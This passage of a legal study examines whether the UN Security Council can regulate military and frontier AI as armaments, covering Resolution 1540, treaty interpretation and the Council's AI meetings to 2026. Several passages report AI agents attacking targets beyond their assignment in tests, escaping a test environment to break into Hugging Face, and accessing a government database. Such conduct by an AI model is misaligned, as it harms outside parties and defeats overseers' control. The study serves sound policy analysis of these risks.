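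The Council could therefore make a "plan" about armaments binding if it acted under Chapter VII. In 2006, shortly after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, the Council went further and ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, without making anything depend on its acceptance. North Korea rejected the resolution at once and has tested more weapons since. The legal duty did not depend on consent in either case, but consent greatly affected what inspectors could do.

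Each order followed specific acts by one government. The orders support the view that the Council can limit the arms of a state that has created a threat, but they give little support to a system covering nearly two hundred states, most of which have created no such threat.

### Resolution 1540 and its critics

In 2004 the Council imposed rules about weapons on every state through Resolution 1540. The resolution forbids states to help terrorists and other non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to pass and enforce laws that forbid such groups to make or obtain these weapons, and to control related materials. The sponsors wanted to fill a gap in the existing treaties. The Council found that the spread of these weapons was a threat to the peace, but it did not name a particular country or event as the source of the threat.

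The five permanent members negotiated the draft among themselves for months before most governments saw it. Six states, including South Africa and Switzerland, then asked for an open debate, and more than a quarter of the UN's 191 members signed up to speak. The record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), held on 22 April, contains the fullest argument governments have had about whether the Council may make law for all states.

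Algeria's delegate supported the draft's aim but said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate on behalf of the international community. Indonesia's delegate said states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily and that global legislation by the Council was inconsistent with the Charter. Cuba's delegate wanted disarmament obligations to come from treaties that states had negotiated, signed and ratified. India's delegate asked who would "monitor the monitors" and warned that giving the Council legislative powers could upset its balance with the General Assembly. He said his country would not accept outside standards on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction.

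Pakistan raised the most thorough objections. Its delegate doubted that the Council had the right to prescribe national legislation, and thought it was the wrong body to oversee non-proliferation because five of its members kept nuclear weapons and could veto any action. He also denied that Chapter VII applied. He said terrorists might one day get such weapons, but the danger was not imminent and so was not a threat to the peace under Article 39.

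This last objection relies on a stricter test than the Charter's, since the word "imminent" does not appear in Article 39. As evidence that the danger was more than speculative, the British delegate cited Osama bin Laden's description of getting nuclear weapons as a "duty", al-Qaeda's experiments with toxins, the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo metro and the anthrax letters of 2001. The sponsors did not really answer Pakistan's point about the veto, which is much harder to answer.

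Several delegates worried about the use of force. Cuba, speaking a year after the United States and its allies had invaded Iraq, feared that a powerful state might take the reference to Chapter VII as permission to attack a country it suspected. The United Kingdom assured them that any enforcement would need a new decision by the Council.

To avoid that risk, Brazil and Algeria suggested leaving Chapter VII out, because Article 25 already obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Court's 1971 opinion on Namibia partly supports them, since the judges held that Article 25 is not confined to enforcement measures. But the suggestion could have given the Council more power than the sponsors wanted. If the Council could make general law under Article 25 alone, it would not need to find a threat first, and it might declare an armaments plan to be a decision and bypass the governments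 that are supposed to receive it. The Charter's wording is an obstacle to this, because members accept decisions made "in accordance with the present Charter", which requires general arms plans to be submitted to them.

South Africa pointed out that the draft, unlike its own law and existing export-control arrangements, did not list the controlled items, and could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics that handled the same materials. The Council had deliberately left the details to governments. France's delegate explained that the Council would set the goals and each state would choose its own penalties and regulations. A ceiling on armaments could not work that way, because someone would have to decide how many missiles or combat aircraft each country could keep, and few governments would leave that decision to the Council's fifteen members.

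The defenders argued that the matter was urgent. Singapore's delegate agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said that negotiations could take years. Spain's delegate said that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and should therefore consult widely and preferably act by consensus. Many delegates would accept such a law as an exception. Switzerland's delegate would allow it only in response to an urgent need, and wanted the measures to be provisional and open to review. Japan's delegate supported a resolution but urged the Council not to undermine the stability of international law.

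The sponsors revised the draft three times. They dropped a reference to interdiction (intercepting suspect cargoes) at China's request, and added a mention of states' disarmament obligations. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously (United Nations, 2004). Pakistan voted in favour, though its delegate told the Council that it "cannot legislate for the world". The resolution he had just supported ordered every state to adopt laws, so his statement is best read as a warning against doing it again. The committee that follows up the resolution was first given a two-year term, which the Council has since extended to 2032, but the duties on states have no end date.

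### Can the Council legislate?

Lawyers were already arguing about this before the debate, because in 2001 the Council had ordered all states, in resolution 1373, to criminalise the financing of terrorism. The British scholar Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Council had exceeded its powers. In his view, governments gave it its Chapter VII powers to respond to specific threats, and general rules of indefinite duration fall outside that purpose. Stefan Talmon, a German international lawyer, disagreed in 2005. He accepted that the Council was legislating, since its rules were general and abstract, but thought that Article 39 could cover a kind of danger as well as a particular crisis. He also thought that the Council still had to act in the interest of peace and keep its measures proportionate.

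Those who doubt that the Council can make binding general rules often cite the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Council created in 1993. Its appeal judges wrote in 1995 that the UN system has "no legislature, in the technical sense of the term". But they were answering a defendant who claimed that only a legislature could set up a court, and they upheld the Council's power to create the tribunal. So the passage is better evidence that the Council is not a parliament than that it cannot make a binding general rule.

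States seem to have come to tolerate some legislation by the Council since 2001. The votes were unanimous, and most governments have sent reports to the committee on resolution 1540. Practice has changed the Charter before, as when states stopped treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Arsanjani (2019), in a report for the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, discussed abstention and the Council's legislative power in the same part of the study.

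But states accepted the laws of 2001 and 2004 for narrow purposes, and many of them said so. Those laws restrict terrorists and smugglers, whom no government openly defends, and leave every state's own arsenal as it was. In 2004 the Council left out even a short list of disarmament duties, because the British and Spanish delegates thought that more on disarmament would cause deadlock or dilute the text. The Council limited Iraq's arsenal in 1991, but that decision covered only one state. General arms limits would have to bind every state, as in 2004, and restrict national arsenals, as in 1991, and the Council has never made a decision that did both. Even on Talmon's view, it would be hard to show that arms ceilings for every peaceful state were a proportionate response to a threat.

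The Council's best legal route to general limits on arms is therefore an Article 26 plan that states accept. Chapter VII is more plausible for a narrow rule, such as a ban on one especially dangerous kind of weapon, if the Council can show a threat that the rule would reduce. The table compares the two routes.

| Instrument | Trigger | Whom it binds | Does it need consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26 plan | The Council's standing duty; no threat required | Nobody, until states accept it | Yes, from each state |
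| Treaty based on a plan | Enough ratifications | The states that ratify it | Yes, from each state |
| Resolution 687 (1991) | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | Iraq, on its own weapons | Not for the legal duty, but the ceasefire depended on Iraq's acceptance |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | The spread of weapons of mass destruction, as a general threat to the peace | All states, on dealings with non-state groups | No |
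| General arms limits under Chapter VII (never tried) | A finding that armaments in general threaten the peace | All states, if the order were lawful | No, but each permanent member could veto it |

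## Do military AI and frontier AI count as armaments?

The Security Council can use its Chapter VII powers against anything it finds to be a threat to the peace, whether or not it is a weapon. Article 26 lets the Council plan only for the regulation of "armaments", a word the Charter's drafters did not define. An Article 26 plan could therefore cover AI only if some AI systems are armaments or if controls on AI help to regulate armaments.

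Military AI ranges from weapons that choose their own targets to software that proposes targets to an officer. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build most of these models and sell them for ordinary work such as writing and programming, but some can also break into computer systems.

### How lawyers interpret an old treaty word

Lawyers interpret treaties by rules that states wrote down in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also consider the parties' later conduct if it shows agreement on a meaning, and may check the drafting records if doubt remains.

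In ordinary English, armaments are the weapons and equipment of armed forces, though the word can also mean everything a country has ready for war. The context of Article 26 favours the narrower meaning. The article calls for the least "diversion for armaments of the world's human and economic resources", which treats resources such as workers, factories and money as separate from the armaments that use them up. The article's purpose supports a more flexible reading, because limits on the cost and danger of arming would achieve little if a state could escape them by inventing a new weapon.

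The best guide to how the Vienna rules apply to an old text is *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over a river. The International Court of Justice had to interpret a treaty of 1858. It applied the Vienna rules, although the treaty was much older than the Vienna Convention and Nicaragua had never joined the convention, because the rules reflect customary law. For the same reason, they also apply to the Charter.

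The 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of the San Juan River "con objetos de comercio", which the judges translated as "for the purposes of commerce". By the time of the lawsuit, Costa Rican boats were carrying tourists. Nicaragua argued that commerce had meant trade in goods in 1858, so the right did not cover passenger boats. Costa Rica argued that commerce meant almost any dealings between people, including trips by officials who provided health care, schooling and security. The judges accepted neither argument.

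The judges agreed with Nicaragua that a word's original meaning can matter, and noted that the Court had kept to it in some earlier cases. But they described two situations in which it does not settle the question. In the first, the parties have changed the meaning through later practice that amounts to a tacit agreement. In the second, the parties used a generic term, one that refers to a whole class of things, in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration. The judges then presume that the parties knew the meaning would evolve and intended it to. "Commerce" was a generic term in a perpetual treaty, so it had its present meaning, which included carrying tourists for a fare.

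The judges rejected Costa Rica's argument because it would have extended the right of passage to nearly every trip on the river, leaving the words "for the purposes of commerce" with almost no effect. Police boats therefore had no such right under that clause.

"Armaments" meets the Court's conditions well, because it refers to a class of things and the Charter has no end date. The drafters had also seen tanks and bombers become major weapons within about thirty years, so they can hardly have thought the class was complete. The atomic bomb soon showed that it was not. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court held that the Charter's rules on the use of force apply whatever weapons a state uses.

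A government that disliked a plan could not insist on the narrowest meaning of "armaments" merely because limits on arms restrict its sovereignty. Nicaragua made that argument about the river, and the judges answered that a clause limiting sovereignty needs no special interpretation, whether restrictive or expansive.

*Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), a commentary on the judgment, observed that the ruling attracted attention because lawyers had mostly associated evolving meanings with human rights treaties. *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reported the scholar Marko Milanovic's criticism that the Court was confused about what interpretation is. Many cases do not need an evolving meaning, because a word can keep its meaning while people invent new things that it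 describes. An armed drone, for example, is an armament in the same sense that a bomber was in 1945. The Court's method matters for things that would have puzzled a reader in 1945, such as a computer program.

### Narrow, functional and broad readings

On a narrow reading, armaments are weapons and the vehicles that carry them. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their arms transfers, contains the most concrete list. According to UNODA, its seven categories are battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. The UN also asks for data on small arms.

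Expert groups review the Register's list from time to time. In 2016 one group recommended to the UN General Assembly that armed drones have their own place in the combat aircraft category, and they now do. Other new weapons are still missing. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that armed sea drones fall outside the warship category because they weigh far less than 500 tonnes and generally cannot launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres. According to a UN transcript, one delegation to the Assembly's disarmament committee was sceptical of attempts to expand the Register.

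The Register is good evidence of what governments agree to include, but not of what the word "armaments" excludes. It leaves out drone boats that sink ships by hitting them, though these are clearly armaments. It also leaves out nuclear warheads, because it deals only with conventional arms. The UN's early commissions clearly thought that atomic bombs were armaments, so the narrow reading has to cover weapons in general and not only the Register's seven categories.

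A functional reading classifies a thing by what it does in an attack. UN practice supports two versions, a targeting test and an effect test.

Under the targeting test, armaments include whatever serves to select and attack targets. The Register partly reflects this test. Its entry for armed drone helicopters, quoted in UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems*, requires "an integrated fire control and aiming system", so the aiming equipment helps to make the aircraft a weapon. Governments use similar terms in their Geneva talks on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated.

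The effect test comes from the 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction, which covers new weapons with effects comparable to those it lists. In 2017 the UN General Assembly declared itself determined to prevent the emergence of such weapons, citing resolutions on the subject going back to 1996. But the definition applies only to "weapons", so nothing else qualifies, however destructive it is. An American proposal in the Commission for Conventional Armaments would have removed that condition. TIME's *Armaments*, a brief news item from the period, reported that the adviser Franklin Lindsay wanted to include "any instrument or invention" that could destroy life and property on the scale of a plague or an earthquake. A computer program could have met the proposed definition much more easily than the one the commission adopted.

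On a broad reading, armaments include the industry behind a weapon. The best precedent for this reading is the majority's plan of the late 1940s for international management of uranium mines and enrichment plants. But the plan's supporters wanted international management of the mines as a safeguard, and did not need to claim that a mine was an armament. The UN Security Council also listed safeguards separately from the regulation of armaments in its 1947 instructions to the commission on conventional arms.

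A plan can therefore limit one thing and control another to make that limit work. Article 26 refers to a "system", and a system for limiting missiles could include inspections of the factories that make them. The judges in the river case reasoned similarly. They found that villagers' free trips to a school or a doctor were not commerce, but still allowed them because the treaty had placed the border on the villagers' bank and its drafters could not have meant to cut them off from the river. By analogy, the Council could include controls on an industry in its plan if it could not limit the weapons without them. This is a better argument for covering industry than stretching the word "armaments".

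### Five cases

The readings give different answers for five kinds of AI system or equipment.

| Case | Narrow reading | Functional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that proposes targets | No | Yes, if its makers designed it for attacks | Yes |
| AI in nuclear command | No, but the missiles and warheads count | Yes, if it helps to choose targets or launch | Yes |
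| General-purpose model with strong offensive cyber ability | No | Only after someone adapts it for attack, unless its effects reach the 1948 level | Possibly |
| Data centre that trains such models | No | No | Yes |

An autonomous weapon is an armament under any reading of the term. The Register's entry for drones covers aircraft "designed, equipped or modified to engage targets", whether a pilot or a program chooses the target. The same wording would cover a commercial drone that a soldier had fitted with bombs.

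The long-running dispute between governments over how to define autonomous weapons hardly matters for Article 26. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe the main disagreements in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because a looser one might include guided missiles. Most other states think that selecting a target includes identifying it. China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep the word "lethal", which most states would delete. These choices will decide what a treaty on autonomous weapons covers, but the Council could include all of these weapons in a plan, because guided missiles and weapons that destroy only radar stations are armaments too.

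Software that proposes targets is harder to classify because it destroys nothing. It might sift drone video and intercepted calls and rank people or buildings as possible targets, and an officer would then decide whether to attack. One argument for counting it as an armament is that bombsights and artillery computers also left the decision to a person, and a reader in 1945 would readily have seen a bombsight as part of a bomber's armament. Software that proposes which building to attack performs a larger part of the attack than a device that helps the crew hit it.

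Export controls support this view. The Wassenaar Arrangement's common munitions list includes fire-control equipment and software specially designed for military command and intelligence. The list is weak evidence of an agreement about the Charter, since the arrangement has only 42 members and China is not one of them. It is better evidence of ordinary usage, because most large arms exporters are members.

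On the other hand, a human analyst with a map can do the same job and is plainly not an armament. An army may also use the same image-recognition software to find targets and to count trucks in its own depots. The sensible test is what the program was designed or adapted to do, though how an army uses it also matters. According to Bruun and colleagues, one danger that governments described to the UN Secretary-General in 2025 was that AI could shorten the time available for targeting decisions. If an officer has only a few seconds to approve each proposed target, the software is in practice selecting the targets.

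In nuclear command, AI could sort warning data from satellites and radar, help plan strikes, or pass on orders. Strike planning is part of an attack, so software for it would pass the targeting test. Early-warning software is a less clear case, since it also helps a government avoid launching by mistake. The Council could leave this question open, because regulation can extend to how states use their weapons. A rule that only a human may decide to use a nuclear weapon governs the use of warheads. Secretary-General António Guterres asked the nuclear states in 2025 to agree on such a rule.

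Disarmament discussions have covered the use of weapons as well as their production, although one could object that rules on use belong to the law of war and that the drafters of Article 26 had sizes and numbers in mind. In 1946 delegates discussed a ban on using atomic weapons together with a ban on making them. Governments now also treat AI in nuclear command as a disarmament subject. The disarmament committee's 2025 report to the UN General Assembly lists a draft resolution on the risks of such AI beside drafts on nuclear disarmament and an arms race in outer space.

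The case for counting general-purpose models as armaments became serious in 2026. In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber ability under its own safety rules. It planned to restrict the full abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off. In more than a quarter of the simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, through software those targets relied on. However, a company's risk category is not a legal classification, and the institute's targets were simulated.

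The result of the targeting test depends on what people have done with the model. OpenAI built it for general use, so in its ordinary form it is no more an armament than a commercial drone without explosives. If a military cyber unit adapted it to attack an enemy's networks, the adapted version would be an armament. Wassenaar members took a similar approach in 2019, when they added software "specially designed or modified" for offensive military cyber operations to their munitions list.

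The comparison with a drone is imperfect, because a drone cannot blow up a tank until someone fits it with explosives, while a model with filters already has the ability to attack. Its developer, or a thief with a copy, could release that ability by removing the filters. In this respect the model is more like a loaded gun with the safety catch on, although a gun has no use comparable to helping a bank or a hospital find and repair flaws in its own systems. The unrequested attacks in the British tests are a reason to regulate the model as a hazard, but they do not settle whether it is an armament, because something is an armament only if people prepare it for use against an enemy.

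The effect test is much harder to pass. Hackers have cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine and disrupted British hospitals, but no cyberattack has killed people on anything like the scale of an atomic bomb or a nerve gas attack, and the 2026 tests did not show that a model could do so. A system that an army had prepared to disable a whole country's power and water supplies might qualify. A chatbot that helped a terrorist grow a lethal germ would not qualify, because the germ would be the weapon.

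Of the five cases, data centres have the weakest case for counting as armaments. Companies train frontier models in them, and proposals to restrict these models often focus on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. This makes a data centre look like an enrichment plant, a large and expensive site that a government needs to make the dangerous product.

The comparison breaks down because highly enriched uranium has few uses apart from bombs and some reactors, while a data centre can train a weather model one month and a model with hacking ability the next. Even the second model will do mostly civilian work. The supporters of the atomic plans also knew which weapon they wanted to eliminate. If an army builds a data centre to train targeting software, the Council can call the software an armament and treat the centre like an arms factory. For a company's data centre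 that trains a general-purpose model, the Council would have to defend the disputed claims that the model is an armament and that nobody can regulate it without controlling the building.

### Copying, civilian use and the reach of the word

One objection to calling any software an armament is that governments do not stockpile it. Numerical limits can work for tanks, but an army can copy a program onto a thousand computers in an afternoon, so the baselines and equal percentage cuts that took up so much of the 1948 debate would be meaningless.

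This is a good argument against regulating software by number, but it does not show that software cannot be an armament. A laboratory can grow a large stock of germs from a small sample, yet governments have treated biological weapons as weapons since at least 1948 and have regulated them mainly by kind. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five international security agreements, shows how this can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work. A ban on some kind of military software could fail in the same way. Large models are slightly easier to police, since running them takes a lot of specialised hardware, which inspectors can count.

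One objection is that a product should not count as an armament when nearly all its users are peaceful. The same problem arises with chemicals. Factories use chlorine to purify water, and the German army used it to kill soldiers in 1915. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. The Council could similarly define military AI by its intended use and exclude other AI. According to Bruun and colleagues, many governments have told the UN that they want rules based on how armies use AI, not on the technology itself.

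Defining a weapon by its purpose works less well for a general-purpose model than for a chemical. An inspector who finds tonnes of a nerve agent's ingredients in a country with no industry that needs them has some evidence of that country's intentions. A copy of a model looks the same whether its owner plans to write advertisements or attack a power grid. Inspectors would have to examine how the owner had adapted the model, and companies would resist this. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing proprietary information.

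UN members' recent practice also counts against treating frontier AI as an arms question. In 2025 they created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it, and limited both to non-military uses. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation at the UN between military and civilian AI governance. Under the Vienna rules, later practice counts only if it shows agreement about the treaty's meaning, and members did not create these bodies to interpret Article 26. But if most governments thought that general-purpose models were armaments, they would probably not have excluded military uses. A separate civilian track need not prevent arms control, since the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes nuclear power and also inspects the industry for signs of weapons work.

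The strongest objection to the broad reading is that it would let the Council plan for most of the world economy. If whatever supports a weapon is an armament, then steel, oil, electricity, lorries and universities all count, because armies depend on them at least as much as on data centres. The reply that the Council would use this power modestly is weak, because it gives no reason to include data centres and leave out steelworks. The opening words of Article 26, about diverting resources to armaments, would also make no sense if factories and computers were already armaments. The judges in the river case rejected Costa Rica's broad definition of commerce for a similar reason.

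Only the narrower claim remains, that a plan may include controls on an industry when the limits on weapons would not work without them. The Council would then have to show, for steelworks and data centres alike, why a particular limit depended on a particular control. That would be easy for a factory that makes guidance systems and difficult for a commercial data centre.

### Which cases fit

The functional reading has the best support. Unlike the Register's list, it covers sea drones and atomic bombs, and it keeps the distinction between armaments and the resources that go into them. On any reading, Article 26 covers autonomous weapons and a rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. Targeting software, software for nuclear strike planning and a general-purpose model that an army has adapted for cyberattacks are arguable, but the case for including them is stronger than the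 case against. Counting the same model in commercial use as an armament would strain the text, whatever its abilities, unless someone can show effects on the scale of the 1948 definition. Counting a commercial data centre would strain it further.

The Council itself would first decide what counts as an armament. At San Francisco, a committee of delegates accepted that each UN organ would interpret the parts of the Charter that concern its own work, but that an interpretation would not be binding unless members generally accepted it. The Council could therefore include commercial models in a plan, and governments that thought it had gone too far could refuse the plan.

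## How far has the Security Council gone on AI?

The Security Council has held five main meetings on AI, the first in July 2023 and the latest in November 2026, and none is known to have produced an agreed text. Speakers asked for binding rules, independent checks on frontier models and a ban on weapons that work without human control, but mostly expected other bodies to write the rules. Governments are discussing limits on military AI in the General Assembly, in Geneva and in talks between Washington and Beijing.

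### The first three meetings

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting, and the briefers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi. Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapon systems that function without human control. He also welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Russia's delegate doubted that the Council should be discussing AI and thought experts should debate it elsewhere first. The members did not agree on any further action.

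The United States convened the second meeting on 19 December 2024, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair. Guterres warned that every delay in setting international limits increased the risk. The Council again did not agree on a text. The Biden administration was willing to use the UN to set at least general principles, and in March 2024 it had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. American policy changed when Donald Trump took office a month after the Council met.

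South Korea convened the third meeting, an open debate on 24 September 2025. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, Guterres repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. He also wanted decisions on the use of nuclear weapons to be made only by humans, and AI regulation to be consistent worldwide. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the members that AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions. He wanted governments to supervise developers and fund much more safety research.

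The Stimson Center, an American think tank, found that many developing countries' fear of being left behind was a recurring theme of the debate. A government with no advanced AI of its own may care more about getting access to the technology than about limiting it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in the same debate that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. The debate produced no Council text either.

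### The statement by four members

On 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year term on the Council, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. The four governments recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and security and promised to "remain seized" of AI's implications for both, which in UN language means keeping them under consideration. They called for the use of AI to comply with international law, including the laws of war and human rights law, and described AI as an "enabler" of cyberattacks and other threats. They took no position on who should govern AI or whether anyone should limit it.

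Unlike a presidential statement, a joint statement commits only the governments that sign it. Four European states issued this one by themselves, which suggests that the full Council would not have accepted even so mild a text, though there is no evidence that Slovenia asked it to. The Stimson Center thought the vagueness was useful because it let members follow the security effects of AI without first settling whether governing it was the Council's role. That may be right, but the vagueness also left later meetings with little to build on. After Denmark and Greece leave the Council at the end of 2026, France will be the only signatory with a seat.

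### The AI companies at the Council

France convened the fourth meeting on 23 September 2026, when it held the Council's presidency. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the risk that people lose control of them.

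Events over the summer explain the meeting's timing. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

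Bengio, who by then co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, briefed the members alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, and government licensing of frontier AI. The companies claimed that competition forced them to hurry. Bengio replied that the race was their own choice and that they were able to slow down, as they had said they would if they could.

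OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments to share warnings, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* that he wanted governments that answer to their people to write the standards.

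Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to proposing arms control. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested systems that would let states evaluate frontier models themselves. The ban would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540, but the evaluations would provide some of the verification that the convention lacks. Amodei said that the misuse of AI and the loss of control over it were dangerous enough to concern the Council as well as ministries of economy or communications.

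Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that the agents had attacked, worried less about powerful AI than about its unequal distribution between attackers and defenders, and between the largest companies and everyone else. His concern is an argument against any limit that would leave the strongest models with a few companies or governments.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and compared AI with atomic energy at the start of the nuclear age. He argued that the international community had to regulate AI now, as it had regulated the atom then. The comparison is less encouraging than he intended, because the early UN negotiations on atomic energy collapsed. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened only in 1957, and there were already five nuclear powers when governments signed the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968.

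France justified the Council's involvement by arguing that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. This argument concerns threats to the peace, which would fall under Chapter VII, and France did not connect it to the Council's duty to plan the regulation of armaments. The briefers addressed their requests to governments in general, and no briefer is reported to have asked the Council to draw up limits itself. No agreed text followed the meeting.

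### The debate of 24 November 2026

Two months later, Latvia convened the fifth meeting, an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired it. The subject was wider than AI and included drones, mediation and peacekeeping, according to WAM's advance report, *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). Representatives of 85 states and six international organisations took part, according to a Vietnamese report, Huế ngày nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). The briefers included the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross and a vice-president of Microsoft.

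Guterres made his most detailed requests yet, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also asked them to work towards an international framework for managing the risks, with credible and independent oversight, and to hold AI companies to account as they do aircraft and drug makers. In Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), published that morning, he gave governments a year to develop the framework. He also repeated his call for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

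Parts of Guterres's speech overlapped with Article 26. He told the Council that it had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace. He warned of an uncontrolled race that consumed energy, water, minerals and industrial capacity and was already causing tension between countries. The Charter's drafters had a similar concern in 1945 when they called for the least diversion of the world's resources to armaments. But Guterres wanted governments to use two other bodies for the work, the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which covers military uses.

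According to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, argued that new technology had not changed the basic rules and that the foundations of international security, beginning with the UN Charter, were as relevant as ever. Reports of the debate mention no agreed text.

Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports, in an entry for the day of the debate, that a new informal expert group of the Council on technology, peace and security had met for the first time a few days earlier, on 18 November. An informal group can brief diplomats and suggest wording, but it cannot take decisions for the Council.

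### What the Council has adopted

The Council does not appear to have adopted any resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI. The closest text is a presidential statement of October 2024 on scientific developments in general. The United Nations' *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments* (2024) reports that in this statement the members acknowledged that science could help the Council keep the peace and could increase trust and cooperation. Briefers at that meeting discussed AI, but the members set no limits on any technology. In 2021 the Council had also recognised technology as a possible "force multiplier" for UN peacekeepers, but this was about using technology more.

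On 11 September 2026, Security Council members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over wording on new technology and references to particular groups. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), militants' use of AI and drones was expected to dominate that day's briefing. Such a statement could call on governments to keep AI away from terrorists but, like resolution 1540, would not limit what governments themselves have.

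There is no sign that anyone at the five meetings invoked Article 26 or asked the Council to plan the regulation of armaments. Press reports of the 2025 and 2026 meetings mention the Charter in general terms and often mention the laws of war. The verbatim records are much longer and could contain a passing reference to Article 26, particularly in an open debate with dozens of speakers. But the meetings received so much attention that a government's proposal to use the article to limit AI would probably have made the news.

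Academic work on the Council and AI has also concentrated on other articles. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) identifies five gaps in how the Council handles AI. Only one is tied to a particular article. The Council has not worked out when the use of AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39. The paper's summary recommends regular briefings, attention to AI in the Council's work on individual countries, and more use of AI in peace operations, but does not mention Article 26.

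The paper also found that the Council has no agenda item or subsidiary body on AI, and attributes this to insufficient agreement among the permanent members. But a permanent member probably cannot veto the creation of a subsidiary body, so creating one may not legally require them all to agree. Even so, the permanent members have the most to disclose, and a body they boycotted would learn little about their military AI.

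### The United States and China

The clearest disagreement about regulation came at the French meeting of September 2026. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause. He also argued that governments cannot effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), a Hungarian report based on news agencies. He said international dialogue on AI, in the Council or elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

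The argument that AI is too poorly understood to regulate has some force against detailed limits. There is no agreed measure of when a model becomes dangerous, and a ceiling on training compute could be out of date within a year or two as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. The argument has much less force against the common tests and shared incident reports that the briefers had asked for, since these would help governments understand the technology better. Kratsios's warning about global governance suggests that he would object to an international authority even if its rules were good.

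In the Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, crisis management and international cooperation. China already regulates AI at home and requires companies to label AI-generated content. The United States opposed more regulation in the Council, and Trump has said that the country needs no new laws specifically for AI.

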